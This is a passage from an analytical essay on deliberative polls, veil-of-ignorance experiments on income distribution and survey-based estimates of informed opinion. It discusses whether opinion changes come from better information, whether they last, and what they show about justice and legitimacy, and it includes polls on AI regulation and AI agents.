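| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.30 → 2.39 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return legally | 7.93 → 5.32 | 3.26 → 2.44 | 4.67 → 2.88 |
| Issue more visas for low-skilled workers | 4.52 → 6.38 | 7.28 → 8.17 | 2.76 → 1.79 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 4.64 → 6.11 | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
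| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 3.72 → 4.54 | 8.93 → 9.06 | 5.21 → 4.52 |
| Require zero emissions from cars, trucks and buses | 3.25 → 3.15 | 6.91 → 6.09 | 3.66 → 2.94 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.49 → 2.96 | 8.08 → 7.94 | 4.59 → 4.98 |
| Tax capital gains like wages | 4.61 → 4.58 | 6.35 → 6.49 | 1.74 → 1.91 |

Republicans changed most on immigration. The share who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and the share who supported protection for people brought to the country as children rose from 36% to 61%. Democrats moved less, and mostly further in the direction they already favoured. The parties came closer together on these questions because Republicans moved a long way towards the Democrats' position.

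The changes on the environment were smaller and more mixed. Republicans became somewhat more favorable to the Paris agreement but remained slightly opposed on average. Democrats became less enthusiastic about requiring zero-emission vehicles. Neither party changed significantly on the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy. Opinion on capital gains hardly changed.

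People who began at the end of the scale appear to have changed the most. Republicans who had given the refugee proposal a 10 gave it an average of 6.5 afterwards. But someone who starts at 10 can only stay there or move down, so part of this fall would probably have happened without deliberation. The control group helps to estimate that part because its extreme members face the same limit. On immigration, the controls changed very little, and almost all of the deliberators' changes remained statistically significant after Fishkin and colleagues allowed for the controls' changes.

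The 26 proposals were those on which the parties had the most room to converge, so the results don't show whether deliberation narrows milder disagreements. An estimate of what the whole public would think also has to include independents, whom a comparison of party members leaves out.

Fishkin and colleagues also report a large fall in hostility between the parties, measured with a "feeling thermometer" on which people rate how warmly they feel towards each party. They expected this because people tend to like members of another group more after cooperating with them as equals. The fall in hostility complicates the estimate of informed opinion. Someone may soften on immigration because of what they learned about it, or because they now like the people who disagree with them. The next section examines what causes the changes.

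### Polls about artificial intelligence

Organizers have recently applied the method to AI, where rational ignorance is likely to be a serious problem because the technology is new and complicated. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta ran community forums every year from 2022 to 2025. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a forum about AI chatbots and compares its participants with a control group.

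In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on AI regulation with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and control groups of 273 and 67 people. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, participants discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covers systems that help make decisions about matters such as jobs, health care and housing. They considered consumers' rights and the legal responsibilities of the companies that develop or use these systems.

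The Colorado sample has only 52 people, so its percentages have a margin of error of about 14 points, compared with seven for the national sample. The poll could therefore detect only large differences between Coloradans and other Americans. In May 2026, Colorado's legislature also passed a bill to repeal significant parts of the law and delay the rest, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Participants' views on who should be responsible for a harmful decision may still be useful, but their views on repealed provisions are less so.

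In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a second AI poll about AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks for a user. Stanford ran this poll, the Industry-Wide Forum, online with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *People Shaping AI* describes how academics and civil-society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials. Such checks matter more than usual when the sponsors sell the product being discussed.

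Participants favoured agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they also wanted agents to adapt to different cultures, preferably by asking users about their norms rather than guessing from location or language. People consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

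These summary findings describe the views that participants expressed, but not how far deliberation had moved them. Many people would probably ask for a final say over a bank transfer without hours of discussion. The changes on each question, compared with those in a control group, are more useful for estimating informed opinion. The forum's organizers planned a second one for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of questions.

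## Does better information cause the changes in opinion?

A control group can show that a deliberative poll changed people's opinions, but not how. The final answers are good evidence of informed opinion only if people changed their minds because they learned about the issue and weighed the arguments.

Participants in a deliberative poll may change their minds for reasons other than better information. Suppose a woman arrives for the weekend opposed to a carbon tax and leaves in favour of it. She may have learned how the tax works, but she may also have gone along with her group or deferred to a confident lawyer who did most of the talking. The organizers may have left the best argument against the tax out of the briefing, or she may have guessed which answer they hoped for and wanted to please them. She may also be easier to persuade than the people who stayed at home.

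### Changing the order of the issues

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, separated the effects of the formal sessions from those of everything around them. Their deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002 covered two local questions: whether to expand the regional airport, and whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses. The researchers randomly assigned 132 participants to 16 small groups, then randomly chose eight groups to start with the airport and eight to start with revenue sharing. Participants answered the same questions when they were recruited, after the first session and at the end of the weekend.

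By the second survey, everyone had received the same invitation and briefing materials and met the same organizers, but each half had discussed only one issue and questioned experts about it. The table shows how average opinion changed on scales from −1 to 1. Higher scores mean more support for voluntary or state-encouraged revenue sharing over full local control, and for expanding the airport's passenger service over ending it.

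| Issue and period | Airport first | Revenue sharing first |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing, up to the second survey | −0.012 | +0.313 |
| Revenue sharing, second survey to the end | +0.318 | +0.090 |
| Airport, up to the second survey | −0.168 | −0.085 |
| Airport, second survey to the end | +0.004 | +0.033 |

On revenue sharing, people changed their minds mainly when they discussed it. The order of discussion was random, so a difference in who attended can't explain why one half changed their minds and the other didn't. A general wish to please the organizers can't easily explain it either, since both halves had the same reason to please them.

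Participants' knowledge rose at the same time. The researchers asked two factual questions about revenue sharing. Among the half of participants who discussed revenue sharing first, the share of correct answers rose from 24% to 64% by the second survey. Among the other half, it rose from 27% to 34% over the same period, and then to 52% after they had discussed revenue sharing too.

This is good evidence that the sessions changed opinion, but they exposed people to social pressure as well as information. The evidence also can't rule out a slanted briefing, because both halves used the same materials. The Regional Plan Association helped organize the poll, and a group that plans for a whole region might well favour cooperation between towns. Its involvement doesn't show that anyone slanted the briefing, but a critic could reasonably ask for a second poll with materials from someone else.

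By contrast, both halves became less keen on airport expansion before the second survey, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Farrar and colleagues suggest that participants had already changed their minds at home, by reading the briefing and talking to friends and family. The switch from a telephone survey to a paper one may also have mattered.

Farrar and colleagues think the sessions had less effect on the airport question than on revenue sharing because people already knew the arguments about the airport. In the year before the poll, the main local newspaper ran 74 articles about airport expansion and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. Their explanation is plausible, but two issues are too few to test it.

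### Reading, thinking and talking

If people mostly change their minds before they start talking, group pressure can't be the main cause. *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (Goodin and Niemeyer, 2003) examines when opinions changed in a citizens' jury, a small group that hears witnesses and then writes a report. *Deliberation in the Wilderness* (Niemeyer and Blamey, 2005) describes the procedure. Twelve randomly selected residents of Far North Queensland spent four days considering the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Australian rainforest. They visited the road and questioned technical experts and local people. By the end, their preferences were much closer together, and they gave less weight to the symbolic arguments that had dominated the public dispute.

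Goodin and Niemeyer found that the jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. They attribute much of this to "deliberation within", in which people weigh arguments in their own heads. But the information phase came first, when opinions had the most room to change, and the jurors could influence one another informally during it. In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (2023), Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues also point out that the study had no control group.

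Minozzi and colleagues compared group deliberation with solitary deliberation. In 2017, they recruited several hundred constituents of two US senators, one from Idaho and one from North Carolina, to consider immigration reform. They randomly assigned some to an online group discussion with short videos about the policy options. Others watched the same videos alone and completed a questionnaire about the same trade-offs. A third group could view the information or skip it.

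Deliberating alone had clear benefits over just having access to information, and group discussion had almost twice the effect, so talking seems to add something to private reflection. But this result is an average across dozens of survey questions on topics such as satisfaction, knowledge, emotions and whether people felt they had changed their minds. It doesn't show whether group discussion and solitary deliberation lead to the same opinions about immigration. If they do, organizers could estimate informed opinion without the social pressures of a group. Otherwise, someone has to decide which kind of deliberation the ideal requires.

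### Five explanations for a European poll

Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, tried to find out what caused the changes in opinion in Europolis, a deliberative poll held near Brussels before the 2009 European Parliament elections. For three days, 348 people from across the European Union discussed immigration and climate change. Between April and August, their average support for immigration rose from 5.47 to 5.79 on a ten-point scale, while that of 729 controls rose only from 5.08 to 5.10. Participants also became more supportive of action against climate change and more positive about the EU, which was not one of the two topics.

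Sanders tested five explanations against eight attitudes, four about the topics and four about the EU.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual people attended | Weight participants to match the controls in gender, education and political interest | Estimated effect on support for immigration hardly changed, from 0.38 to 0.41 points |
| Knowledge | Change in score on a six-question quiz | No significant effect |
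| Good discussion | Average rating that members gave their small group's discussion | No significant effect |
| Group pressure | Whether people moved towards their small group's initial average | Two significant effects, one in the wrong direction |
| Persuasive arguments | How useful people found the experts, politicians, documents and informal conversations | Two significant effects out of 32 |

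Sanders counted only four statistically significant effects of the last four causes out of 72 possible, about as many as chance alone would produce. The poll clearly changed opinions, but none of these measures explained why.

The result for knowledge is awkward for Fishkin, because in earlier deliberative polls the participants who knew most at the end tended to change their views the most. Those studies used the final level of knowledge, partly because someone who starts with a high score has little room to improve. Sanders also tried that measure, and the result was much the same as with the original one.

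These tests could easily have missed a real cause. A participant might learn a persuasive argument about carbon prices that none of the six quiz questions covered. With only 25 small groups, Sanders had little variation in discussion quality to work with. People may also be poor judges of what clarified their thinking. So the results don't show that learning was unimportant, but they don't support the claim that it caused the changes either.

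Sanders suggests that the whole event may have had a liberal ethos. Academics who organize deliberative polls tend to be liberal, and participants may have picked up their outlook even though the organizers tried to be neutral. The rise in support for the EU fits this idea. But Sanders notes that the only other EU-wide deliberative poll had no such effect, perhaps because it dealt with more divisive questions such as Turkey's possible membership.

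The timing also limits how much the atmosphere in the hotel can explain. Participants' support for putting climate action ahead of economic growth averaged 5.87 out of ten at recruitment, 6.29 on arrival and 6.65 at the end, so more than half of the increase came before they had met. Some of that early increase may have been a general trend, since the controls' answers also moved a little by August. The organizers could have influenced participants before the event through the briefing materials, but not through friendly conversation there. Sanders proposes running otherwise identical polls with a different ethos, which would test the effect of atmosphere much better than further analysis of one poll.

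### Does discussion make groups more extreme?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a more general objection, based on what he calls group polarization. When people who broadly agree discuss an issue, they tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with, because they hear mostly arguments for their own side and want the others to approve of them. If this occurred in deliberative polls, final opinions would depend on which way each group happened to lean at the start.

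Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested this with 63 people in Colorado. Small groups from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), by the same researchers, reports that opinions became more extreme and more alike even when people stated them anonymously, so the participants were not just saying what their neighbours wanted to hear.

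Fishkin and his co-authors reply that the design of deliberative polls avoids this. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) point out that the groups are mixed, the materials are balanced and nobody has to agree. Moderators also discourage people from announcing which policy they favour, which reduces the pressure to conform.

Luskin and colleagues tested the reply on 21 deliberative polls with 372 small groups. They treated each group's opinions on one issue as a case, which gave 2,601 cases, and put all opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. They looked for three distortions. Homogenization means that opinions within a group become more alike. Polarization means that the group's average moves towards the nearer end of the scale. Domination means that the average moves towards the initial view of the men, or of the better-educated or richer members.

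| Possible distortion | Share of cases where it occurred | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | Standard deviation fell by 0.013 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | Average moved 0.022 away from the nearer end |
| Domination by men | 46.4% | Average moved 0.008 towards the men's view |
| Domination by better-educated members | 44.7% | Average moved 0.013 away from their view |
| Domination by richer members | 48.5% | No average movement |

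These effects are small. In a group of 20, two members with outlying views could homogenize the group slightly more than average by each moving a tenth of the scale towards the middle. The average participant's answer moved by about a fifth of the scale, so a refusal to change their minds does not explain the small effects.

The data are strong evidence against the claim that discussion always makes groups more extreme. They don't contradict the Colorado results, because those groups were like-minded and Fishkin's were mixed. They also don't show which safeguard matters, because the two kinds of event differ in several ways. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence about individual features. An experimenter could test the effect of group composition by giving like-minded and mixed groups the same moderators and briefing.

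Luskin and colleagues also draw the bolder conclusion that participants were mostly weighing the merits. They argue that social pressure would produce clear homogenization, polarization and domination, while weighing the merits would produce each only about half the time, which is close to the observed figures.

But influences that affect every group equally can produce the same figures. Suppose ten groups start slightly in favour of a policy and ten start slightly against it. The organizers give them all a one-sided briefing, and every group becomes more favourable by the same small amount. The first ten groups have polarized and the other ten have moderated, so the polarization rate is half. The test therefore can't detect a slanted briefing or a liberal atmosphere, though it can detect pressures that arise within groups.

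Careless answers could also hide some polarization. If a group's first average was unusually high partly because a few members guessed, it would tend to fall the next time even if nobody had changed their mind. The researchers would count this fall as moderation.

### Estimating informed opinion from an ordinary survey

Another way to estimate informed opinion is to look at people who are already well informed. The political scientist Larry Bartels used this approach to simulate how fully informed voters would have voted in US presidential elections, and others have applied it to opinions about policy. Researchers use a survey that includes factual questions about politics to estimate how opinion varies with knowledge among people with similar demographic characteristics. They then predict what each person would think with a high knowledge score and the same other characteristics, and average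 the predictions.

For example, suppose half of a population is rich and half is poor, and a survey asks about a new tax on wealth.

| Group | Share who are well informed | Support among the poorly informed | Support among the well informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Rich | 60% | 40% | 30% |

Let R be 1 for a rich person and 0 for a poor one, and let K be 1 for a well-informed person and 0 for anyone else. The regression is then

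support = 50 − 10R + 20K − 30RK.

The last term allows knowledge to affect rich and poor people differently. In this example, knowledge makes poor people more favourable to the tax and rich people less so.

Actual support is 54% among the poor (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70) and 34% among the rich (0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 30), or 44% overall. To simulate informed opinion, the researcher sets K to 1 for everyone. Support then rises to 70% among the poor and falls to 30% among the rich, or 50% overall. Polling only the well-informed people would give 40%, because three-quarters of them are rich. The simulation tries to change how much poor people know while keeping their interests the same.

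In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus (1998) applied the method to policy questions from American election surveys in 1988 and 1992. The public's modest average knowledge and the differences in knowledge between groups both sometimes distorted the results. The public appeared more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would have if everyone had been fully informed.

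The main weakness is that nobody assigns knowledge at random. Perhaps the well-informed poor people in the example are mostly trade union members, who learned about politics through the union and support the tax out of loyalty to the union. Giving other poor people the same knowledge would then not produce the same opinions. Researchers can control for union membership if they have survey data on it, but they can't control for everything. A deliberative poll avoids this problem because researchers inform people and observe what happens.

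The kind of knowledge a survey measures also matters. Martin Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, found that facts about a particular policy can change opinions even among people who already know a lot about politics. A typical survey quiz tests general political knowledge, but participants in the 1994 British poll learned about prisons and sentencing, not about politics in general. The two methods may therefore estimate the effects of different kinds of knowledge.

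A simulation is also more informative about populations than about individuals. *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*, a post on the blog Bet On It, warns that even if knowledge would change the average person's choices, many people's choices might not change, or might change in the opposite direction. The part of a person's opinion that the regression fails to predict may be a real personal preference rather than a mistake. This matters more when estimating what one particular person would want than when considering a tax that applies to everyone.

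Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared the two methods on the same respondents and found broadly similar estimates. Both showed that knowledge strongly affected individuals' opinions. Many of these effects cancelled out, so average opinion usually changed only modestly, but it changed substantially on a significant minority of issues.

This agreement is some of the best evidence that information matters, because the methods have different weaknesses. Participants in a deliberative poll may conform to their discussion group or try to please the organizers, pressures that survey respondents don't face. The survey method has to assume that well-informed and poorly informed people are otherwise alike, which a deliberative poll avoids. But if both methods predict little change on most issues, they will look similar even if their results differ on the rest. A more demanding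 test would compare their results on the issues where informed opinion would be very different from current opinion.

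## Do people stand by these choices afterwards?

People who choose an income rule behind a veil of ignorance later learn their own place in the distribution, and participants in a deliberative poll go home to their usual friends and news. If they then reject what they chose, the choice is harder to treat as a guide to what is fair or what they want.

Rawls builds a version of this test into the original position. The parties choose once and for all, so they must not agree to a principle that people will be unable to accept once they know their place in society. Rawls calls the difficulty of keeping such an agreement the strains of commitment. Mandle and Reidy (2015), in *Strains of commitment*, describe two problems with a principle that strains people too much. Agreeing to it shows bad faith, because the parties are promising something they are unlikely to do. And any stability in a society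 based on it would come mostly from coercion, false beliefs and alienation. Rawls uses this argument against utilitarianism, which may require some people to live very badly for the sake of larger gains to others.

People can pass this test without liking every consequence of the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Rawls expects people to have a sense of justice, meaning that they want to do what justice requires and normally act on that desire. A rich woman who grumbles about a tax but thinks it is fair and pays it can still be committed to the principle behind it.

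A similar test applies to claims about what someone would want if they knew more. Suppose Maria opposes a new road, supports it after a weekend of study, and opposes it again a year later. If she remembers the arguments and now thinks they were bad, her weekend opinion is weak evidence of what she would want on reflection. If she has forgotten them, her weekend opinion may still be good evidence.

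### Living with an income floor

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people are entitled to what they earn. Frohlich and Oppenheimer drew from his view the prediction that support for redistribution would fall once people saw their own earnings taxed, and tested it in 28 groups. They first reported the sessions in *Choosing Justice in Experimental Democracies with Production* (1990). Eighteen groups chose their own rule, and the experimenters imposed a floor of $9,900 a year on the other ten.

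The students then corrected spelling mistakes in dense passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Four corrections earned $1, eight earned $7 and twelve earned $19. The experimenters converted these earnings into annual incomes at a rate of $8,320 per dollar. They taxed students above the floor to top up those below it, and told each student what they had earned and would take home. Each group went through this three times.

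To see whether support lasted, Frohlich and Oppenheimer looked at the ten groups with an imposed floor and eleven that had chosen a plain floor constraint. Of these 105 students, 68 ranked the floor constraint first before starting work, and 66 did so after the third round. Six had abandoned it and four had adopted it. The number who ranked maximizing the average first rose from 20 to 24, a tiny change in the direction Nozick's view would predict.

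Satisfaction with the rule hardly changed either. The average score rose from 3.57 to 3.71 among students who received money overall, and from 3.98 to 4.00 among those who paid. Of 101 students with enough data, 62 ended with the same score they started with, 21 were more satisfied and 18 were less.

These results would be more impressive if the tax had cost more. At the pay rates used, a floor of $9,900 a year was worth only about $1.19 a round. If the members of a group corrected three, four, six, eight and ten mistakes, raising the two lowest earners to the floor would take 63 cents in all, and the top earner would pay about 35 cents out of $13. Frohlich and Oppenheimer say transfers were sometimes sizable, and a group with a higher floor would have needed more. But many taxpayers probably gave up very little, so their continued support shows little about how people would react to a heavy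 tax.

### Did redistribution discourage work?

People can also approve of a rule and still work less under it. The table shows the average number of mistakes students corrected. "Taxpayers" and "recipients" are students who paid or received money over the three rounds combined.

| Students | Origin of the rule | First round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Group chose it | 5.82 | 7.02 |
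| Everyone | Experimenters imposed it | 5.70 | 6.02 |
| Taxpayers | Group chose it | 7.51 | 8.32 |
| Taxpayers | Experimenters imposed it | 7.52 | 8.17 |
| Recipients | Group chose it | 3.66 | 5.42 |
| Recipients | Experimenters imposed it | 3.20 | 3.05 |

Output rose most among recipients in groups that had chosen their rule. This is surprising because recipients had the most opportunity to slack. With a floor of $9,900, a student who corrected four mistakes took home as much as one who corrected none. Frohlich and Oppenheimer suggest that students who had helped choose the rule felt committed to it.

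Ordinary incentives may explain part of the rise. A fifth correction raised a student's earnings to $2.50, about twice that floor, so anyone close to five had a good reason to try harder. Recipients with an imposed floor had this incentive too and did not improve. But the other groups had chosen their own floors, so their recipients did not face exactly the same incentives.

The overall difference between chosen and imposed rules is also uncertain. The rise from 5.82 to 7.02 is statistically significant and the rise from 5.70 to 6.02 is not, but the third-round gap between the two sets of groups is not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.074). The tax may also have reduced students' motivation somewhat while practice made them faster. All 28 groups worked under redistribution, so the experiment could not have detected that loss.

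A student's own opinion of the rule also seemed to matter. Students who ranked their group's rule first improved from 5.42 to 6.92 corrections, while those who preferred another rule fell from 5.24 to 5.03. This comparison overlaps with the previous one, since students with an imposed rule were less likely to favour it. Still, unanimous votes that depend on compromise are a concern, because members who gave way may be less willing to accept the result.

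The groups with an imposed rule also had no discussion, so we can't tell whether choosing or talking made the difference. Frohlich and Oppenheimer point out that output was almost equal in the first round, right after the discussions, and infer that talking alone did not raise it.

Later experiments give some support to each explanation. *Disincentives from Redistribution* (2021) reports that taxing work and redistributing the money discouraged effort much less when participants had voted for the policy than when the experimenters imposed it. *Deliberation improves collective decisions* (Grillos, 2019) reports that in Kenya, taking part in a decision improved the collective outcome when people deliberated, but not when they only took a majority vote. But the improvement came mainly from better strategies for keeping down the cost of contributions, and the evidence that people changed their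 behaviour was weaker. Voting may therefore make a policy more acceptable, while discussion may help people find a better one.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's sessions each lasted only an hour or two. Students could respond to the tax by working less, but they had no decisions to make about training, saving or investment. Three rounds of spelling corrections are a very short test of a principle that Rawls expects people to live under for their whole lives.

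### Keeping an agreement that nobody enforces

Frohlich and Oppenheimer deducted the tax themselves, so students had no chance to break the agreement. An experiment at the University of Granada gave students that chance. Its 236 participants worked in pairs and earned €0.15 for each word they converted into a number code. One randomly chosen member of each pair had ten minutes to work, and the other had six.

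In two of the three versions, each pair had to agree on one of five rules for dividing their joint earnings before they knew who would get the extra time. The agreement was not binding. After the work, each student privately chose how to divide the money and could claim any percentage of it. The experimenters then carried out one of the two choices, picked at random.

About 58% of students agreed on the most popular rule, which let each person keep what they produced in the first six minutes and split the output of the extra four minutes equally. For example, if both students coded five words a minute, they would earn €12 together. If each kept everything they produced, the student with ten minutes would get €7.50 and the other €4.50, but under the popular rule each would get €6. However, either student could ignore the agreement and claim all €12.

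Overall, 60% of students kept their agreement. Among students who had agreed on the popular rule, 68% of those who had discussed the rules with their partner in an online chat kept it, compared with 54% of those who had only exchanged proposals. Students in these two versions were about 27 percentage points more likely to divide the money by that rule than students in a third version with no prior agreement.

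So the agreement influenced what people did even when they would have gained by breaking it, but the veil's influence is less clear. No version had students reach an agreement after learning who had the extra time, so some may have kept the rule because they had promised to, and would have kept a less impartial one too. Students were also under strong pressure to agree, since a pair that failed to do so would have left with only a €3 attendance fee.

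Most students who kept the agreement expected their partner to keep it and thought their partner expected the same of them. This fits Rawls's idea that people are willing to follow fair rules when others will too. But the experimenters asked about these expectations after the students had divided the money, so those who had taken more than their share might have justified it by expecting their partner to do the same.

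About four in ten students broke an agreement they had made within the previous hour. That is a high rate for a principle meant to last a lifetime, although people in real societies usually can't choose how much tax they owe. Weidinger and colleagues found that many people repeated a choice they had made behind the veil even when their new position gave them a reason not to, but the repeated choice was only for a hypothetical round.

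### Ten months after America in One Room

Deliberative polls allow a longer follow-up. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues resurveyed participants in America in One Room before and after the 2020 presidential election (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024). They scored each participant from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), based on answers about the 26 proposals that most divided the parties. The table shows the average scores.

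| Issue | Before the weekend | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

More than two-thirds of the large shift on immigration had disappeared by July 2020, as had most of the conservative shift on the economy. The small shift on health care lasted. But after comparing participants with the control group, Fishkin and colleagues conclude that the effects on policy opinions do not appear to last. Participants' feelings towards the other party had mostly reverted too, according to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a summary of the project for the public.

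In October 2020, a year after the deliberative weekend, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% in the control group.

The weekend probably caused only part of this difference. Participants started out about a third of a point more liberal than the controls, and the share with no education beyond high school was 11 percentage points lower. Fishkin and colleagues show that these initial differences stayed much the same as people dropped out of the surveys, so dropouts do not explain the gap. But the initial differences could still have affected how people voted.

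Fishkin and colleagues therefore used the control group to predict how each participant would vote, from their background and their opinions before the weekend. The predictions were accurate for most participants. The main exceptions were those who had initially scored between 3 and 5, around or slightly left of the middle. More of them supported Biden than the model predicted.

Fishkin and colleagues attribute the lasting effects to a "civic awakening". Participants were more likely than controls to follow the campaign closely and to think that their political opinions were worth listening to. By July, they were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. This knowledge had not increased by the end of the weekend, so they seem to have learned it on their own afterwards. Most of these gains were among people in the middle of the policy scale, who had been the least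 engaged.

To test this explanation, the researchers estimated how much of the weekend's effect passed through each of these changes. If *a* is the effect of attending on, say, following the campaign, and *b* is the effect of following the campaign on voting with attendance held fixed, then the indirect effect is *ab*. For example, if attending made people 10 percentage points more likely to follow the campaign, and following it made them 20 percentage points more likely to vote, the indirect effect would be 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

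Fishkin and colleagues found that engagement helped explain whether people intended to vote at all. The liberal shift in policy opinions over the weekend helped explain support for Biden, adding about two percentage points overall and six among people in the middle of the scale. The results were similar when they used official voting records. These estimates are much smaller than the raw 15-point difference in support for Biden, but they cover only one way the weekend could have affected votes.

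They also depend on the assumption that nothing unmeasured influenced both the intermediate change and the vote. A participant who was already losing faith in Trump in 2019 might have moved left during the weekend and later voted for Biden, without the move causing the vote.

Participants' votes matched their policy opinions more closely than the controls' votes did. This difference was largest for the opinions they held in July 2020 and smallest for those held straight after the weekend. The weekend may therefore have helped people vote in line with their opinions, though mostly the ones they had gone back to.

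### Does reversion discredit the weekend opinion?

Fishkin and colleagues expect reversion because memories fade and people return to their usual social circles and to news that may be one-sided. They think it does not undermine the poll's main purpose, which is to find out what the public thinks when the arguments are fresh. Similarly, a juror forgetting most of the evidence a year after a trial is no reason to doubt the verdict.

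This defence is reasonable, but it could apply to almost any short-lived opinion. People who leave a sales seminar enthusiastic also tend to lose interest at home, and the organizers could blame ordinary life. If the friendly atmosphere in Dallas caused some of the shifts, those shifts would also have faded once participants went home. Warmth towards the other party faded along with the policy shifts, which fits this explanation, but a bitter election campaign could have undone both.

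New events are a less likely cause. The pandemic began between the two surveys and might have given people good reasons to reconsider their views on immigration or the economy. But the control group lived through it too, and its policy opinions changed very little.

Ordinary life can be at least as good a place to form an opinion. A participant who came to support higher immigration at the Dallas deliberative poll might later learn something the experts left out from a neighbour whose school is struggling to teach new arrivals. Returning to an old opinion for that reason would be further reflection.

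A better follow-up could help separate these explanations. Researchers could send half the participants the balanced briefing again after a year, and invite the other half to a friendly reunion with no talk of policy. If the briefing restored the weekend opinions and the reunion didn't, people probably reverted because they forgot what they had learned. Researchers could also show people their earlier answers and reasons, and ask which opinion they now endorse. Someone like Maria could then say whether she had rejected the arguments for the road or just forgotten them.

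Lasting support is not clear evidence of a good procedure either. Support for the floor constraint lasted, but most of its supporters had favoured it from the start, so they had no different opinion to go back to. In America in One Room, people changed their opinions on several issues and then had ten months in which they could change back. A fairer comparison would include only people who changed their minds and count how many still held the new opinion after the same length of time.

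## What do the results prove about justice and legitimacy?

Even if the students had supported the floor constraint for the rest of their lives, and the participants in America in One Room had never gone back to their old opinions, it would take a further argument to show that the floor constraint is just, or that a government should do what the participants wanted. Frohlich and Oppenheimer offer such an argument about justice. Fishkin offers one about public policy, based on an analogy with a patient's consent to treatment.

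### From unanimous groups to valid principles

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's case for the floor constraint rests on the premises that whatever people would unanimously accept under ideal impartiality is just, and that the laboratory approximates those conditions. Their case against the difference principle also needs the premise that a valid principle could win substantial support under ideal conditions. The first premise doesn't imply this, because it makes unanimous acceptance sufficient for validity but not necessary.

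Frohlich and Oppenheimer defend the link between impartiality and justice partly by appeal to tradition. They cite the Roman maxim that nobody should judge his own case, and the Golden Rule, which they read as giving others' concerns the same weight as one's own. They also think people already share a moral sense, because people from very different cultures condemn the same gross injustices, such as giving Native Americans blankets infested with smallpox. If self-interest is what prevents agreement in harder cases, a procedure that removes it should produce agreement there too.

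But as Frohlich and Oppenheimer observe, the easy cases are easy because someone's interests received no weight at all. People can agree that this is wrong and still disagree, as Rawls and Harsanyi do, about how much extra weight the poorest should get when everyone counts for something. Unanimity also protects only those who might end up in one of the positions. Five students could all accept a rule that raised incomes in their own country by polluting a neighbour's rivers, since none of them could draw a chit for a household downstream.

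Even if the premises are true, the conclusion is weaker than it looks, because groups accepted more than one principle. Most chose a floor constraint, but ten chose to maximize the average and seven chose a range constraint. At most five groups decided by majority vote, so at least five of the ten and two of the seven were unanimous. All three principles therefore have a claim to be valid, although they can select three different distributions from the same set. Frohlich and Oppenheimer could say that the principle that the most groups chose has the best claim. This summarizes the data sensibly, but it replaces unanimity with something more like a majority vote among groups.

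Groups like these seldom choose the difference principle from this list of options, but the case against it depends on the claim that they never would, which is harder to show. When Teng and colleagues made a bad start a disadvantage later on, more than half of their students chose the split that was best for the worst-off, though someone who only wanted the highest average would have chosen it too.

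### How good is the comparison with a vacuum?

Frohlich and Oppenheimer think it is not enough to object that a laboratory falls short of the ideal. They cite Plato, who admits in the *Republic* that nobody could build his ideal state exactly and asks only how closely a real state could match it. A critic should instead argue that they have misdescribed impartiality, or that their laboratory is too poor an approximation even for a first test. By comparing the laboratory with an imperfect vacuum, they also commit themselves to a particular test of theories like Rawls's.

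A physicist can test whether a feather and a coin fall equally fast in a vacuum by timing them in a tube while pumping out more and more air. If the difference shrinks steadily towards zero, the physicist can infer what would happen in a perfect vacuum without producing one. A similar test of Rawls's theory would use a series of experiments, each closer to the original position than the last. Suppose 5% of groups chose the difference principle with $10 at stake, 15% with $1,000 and 30% with $100,000. The trend would favour Rawls even though most groups at every level chose something else.

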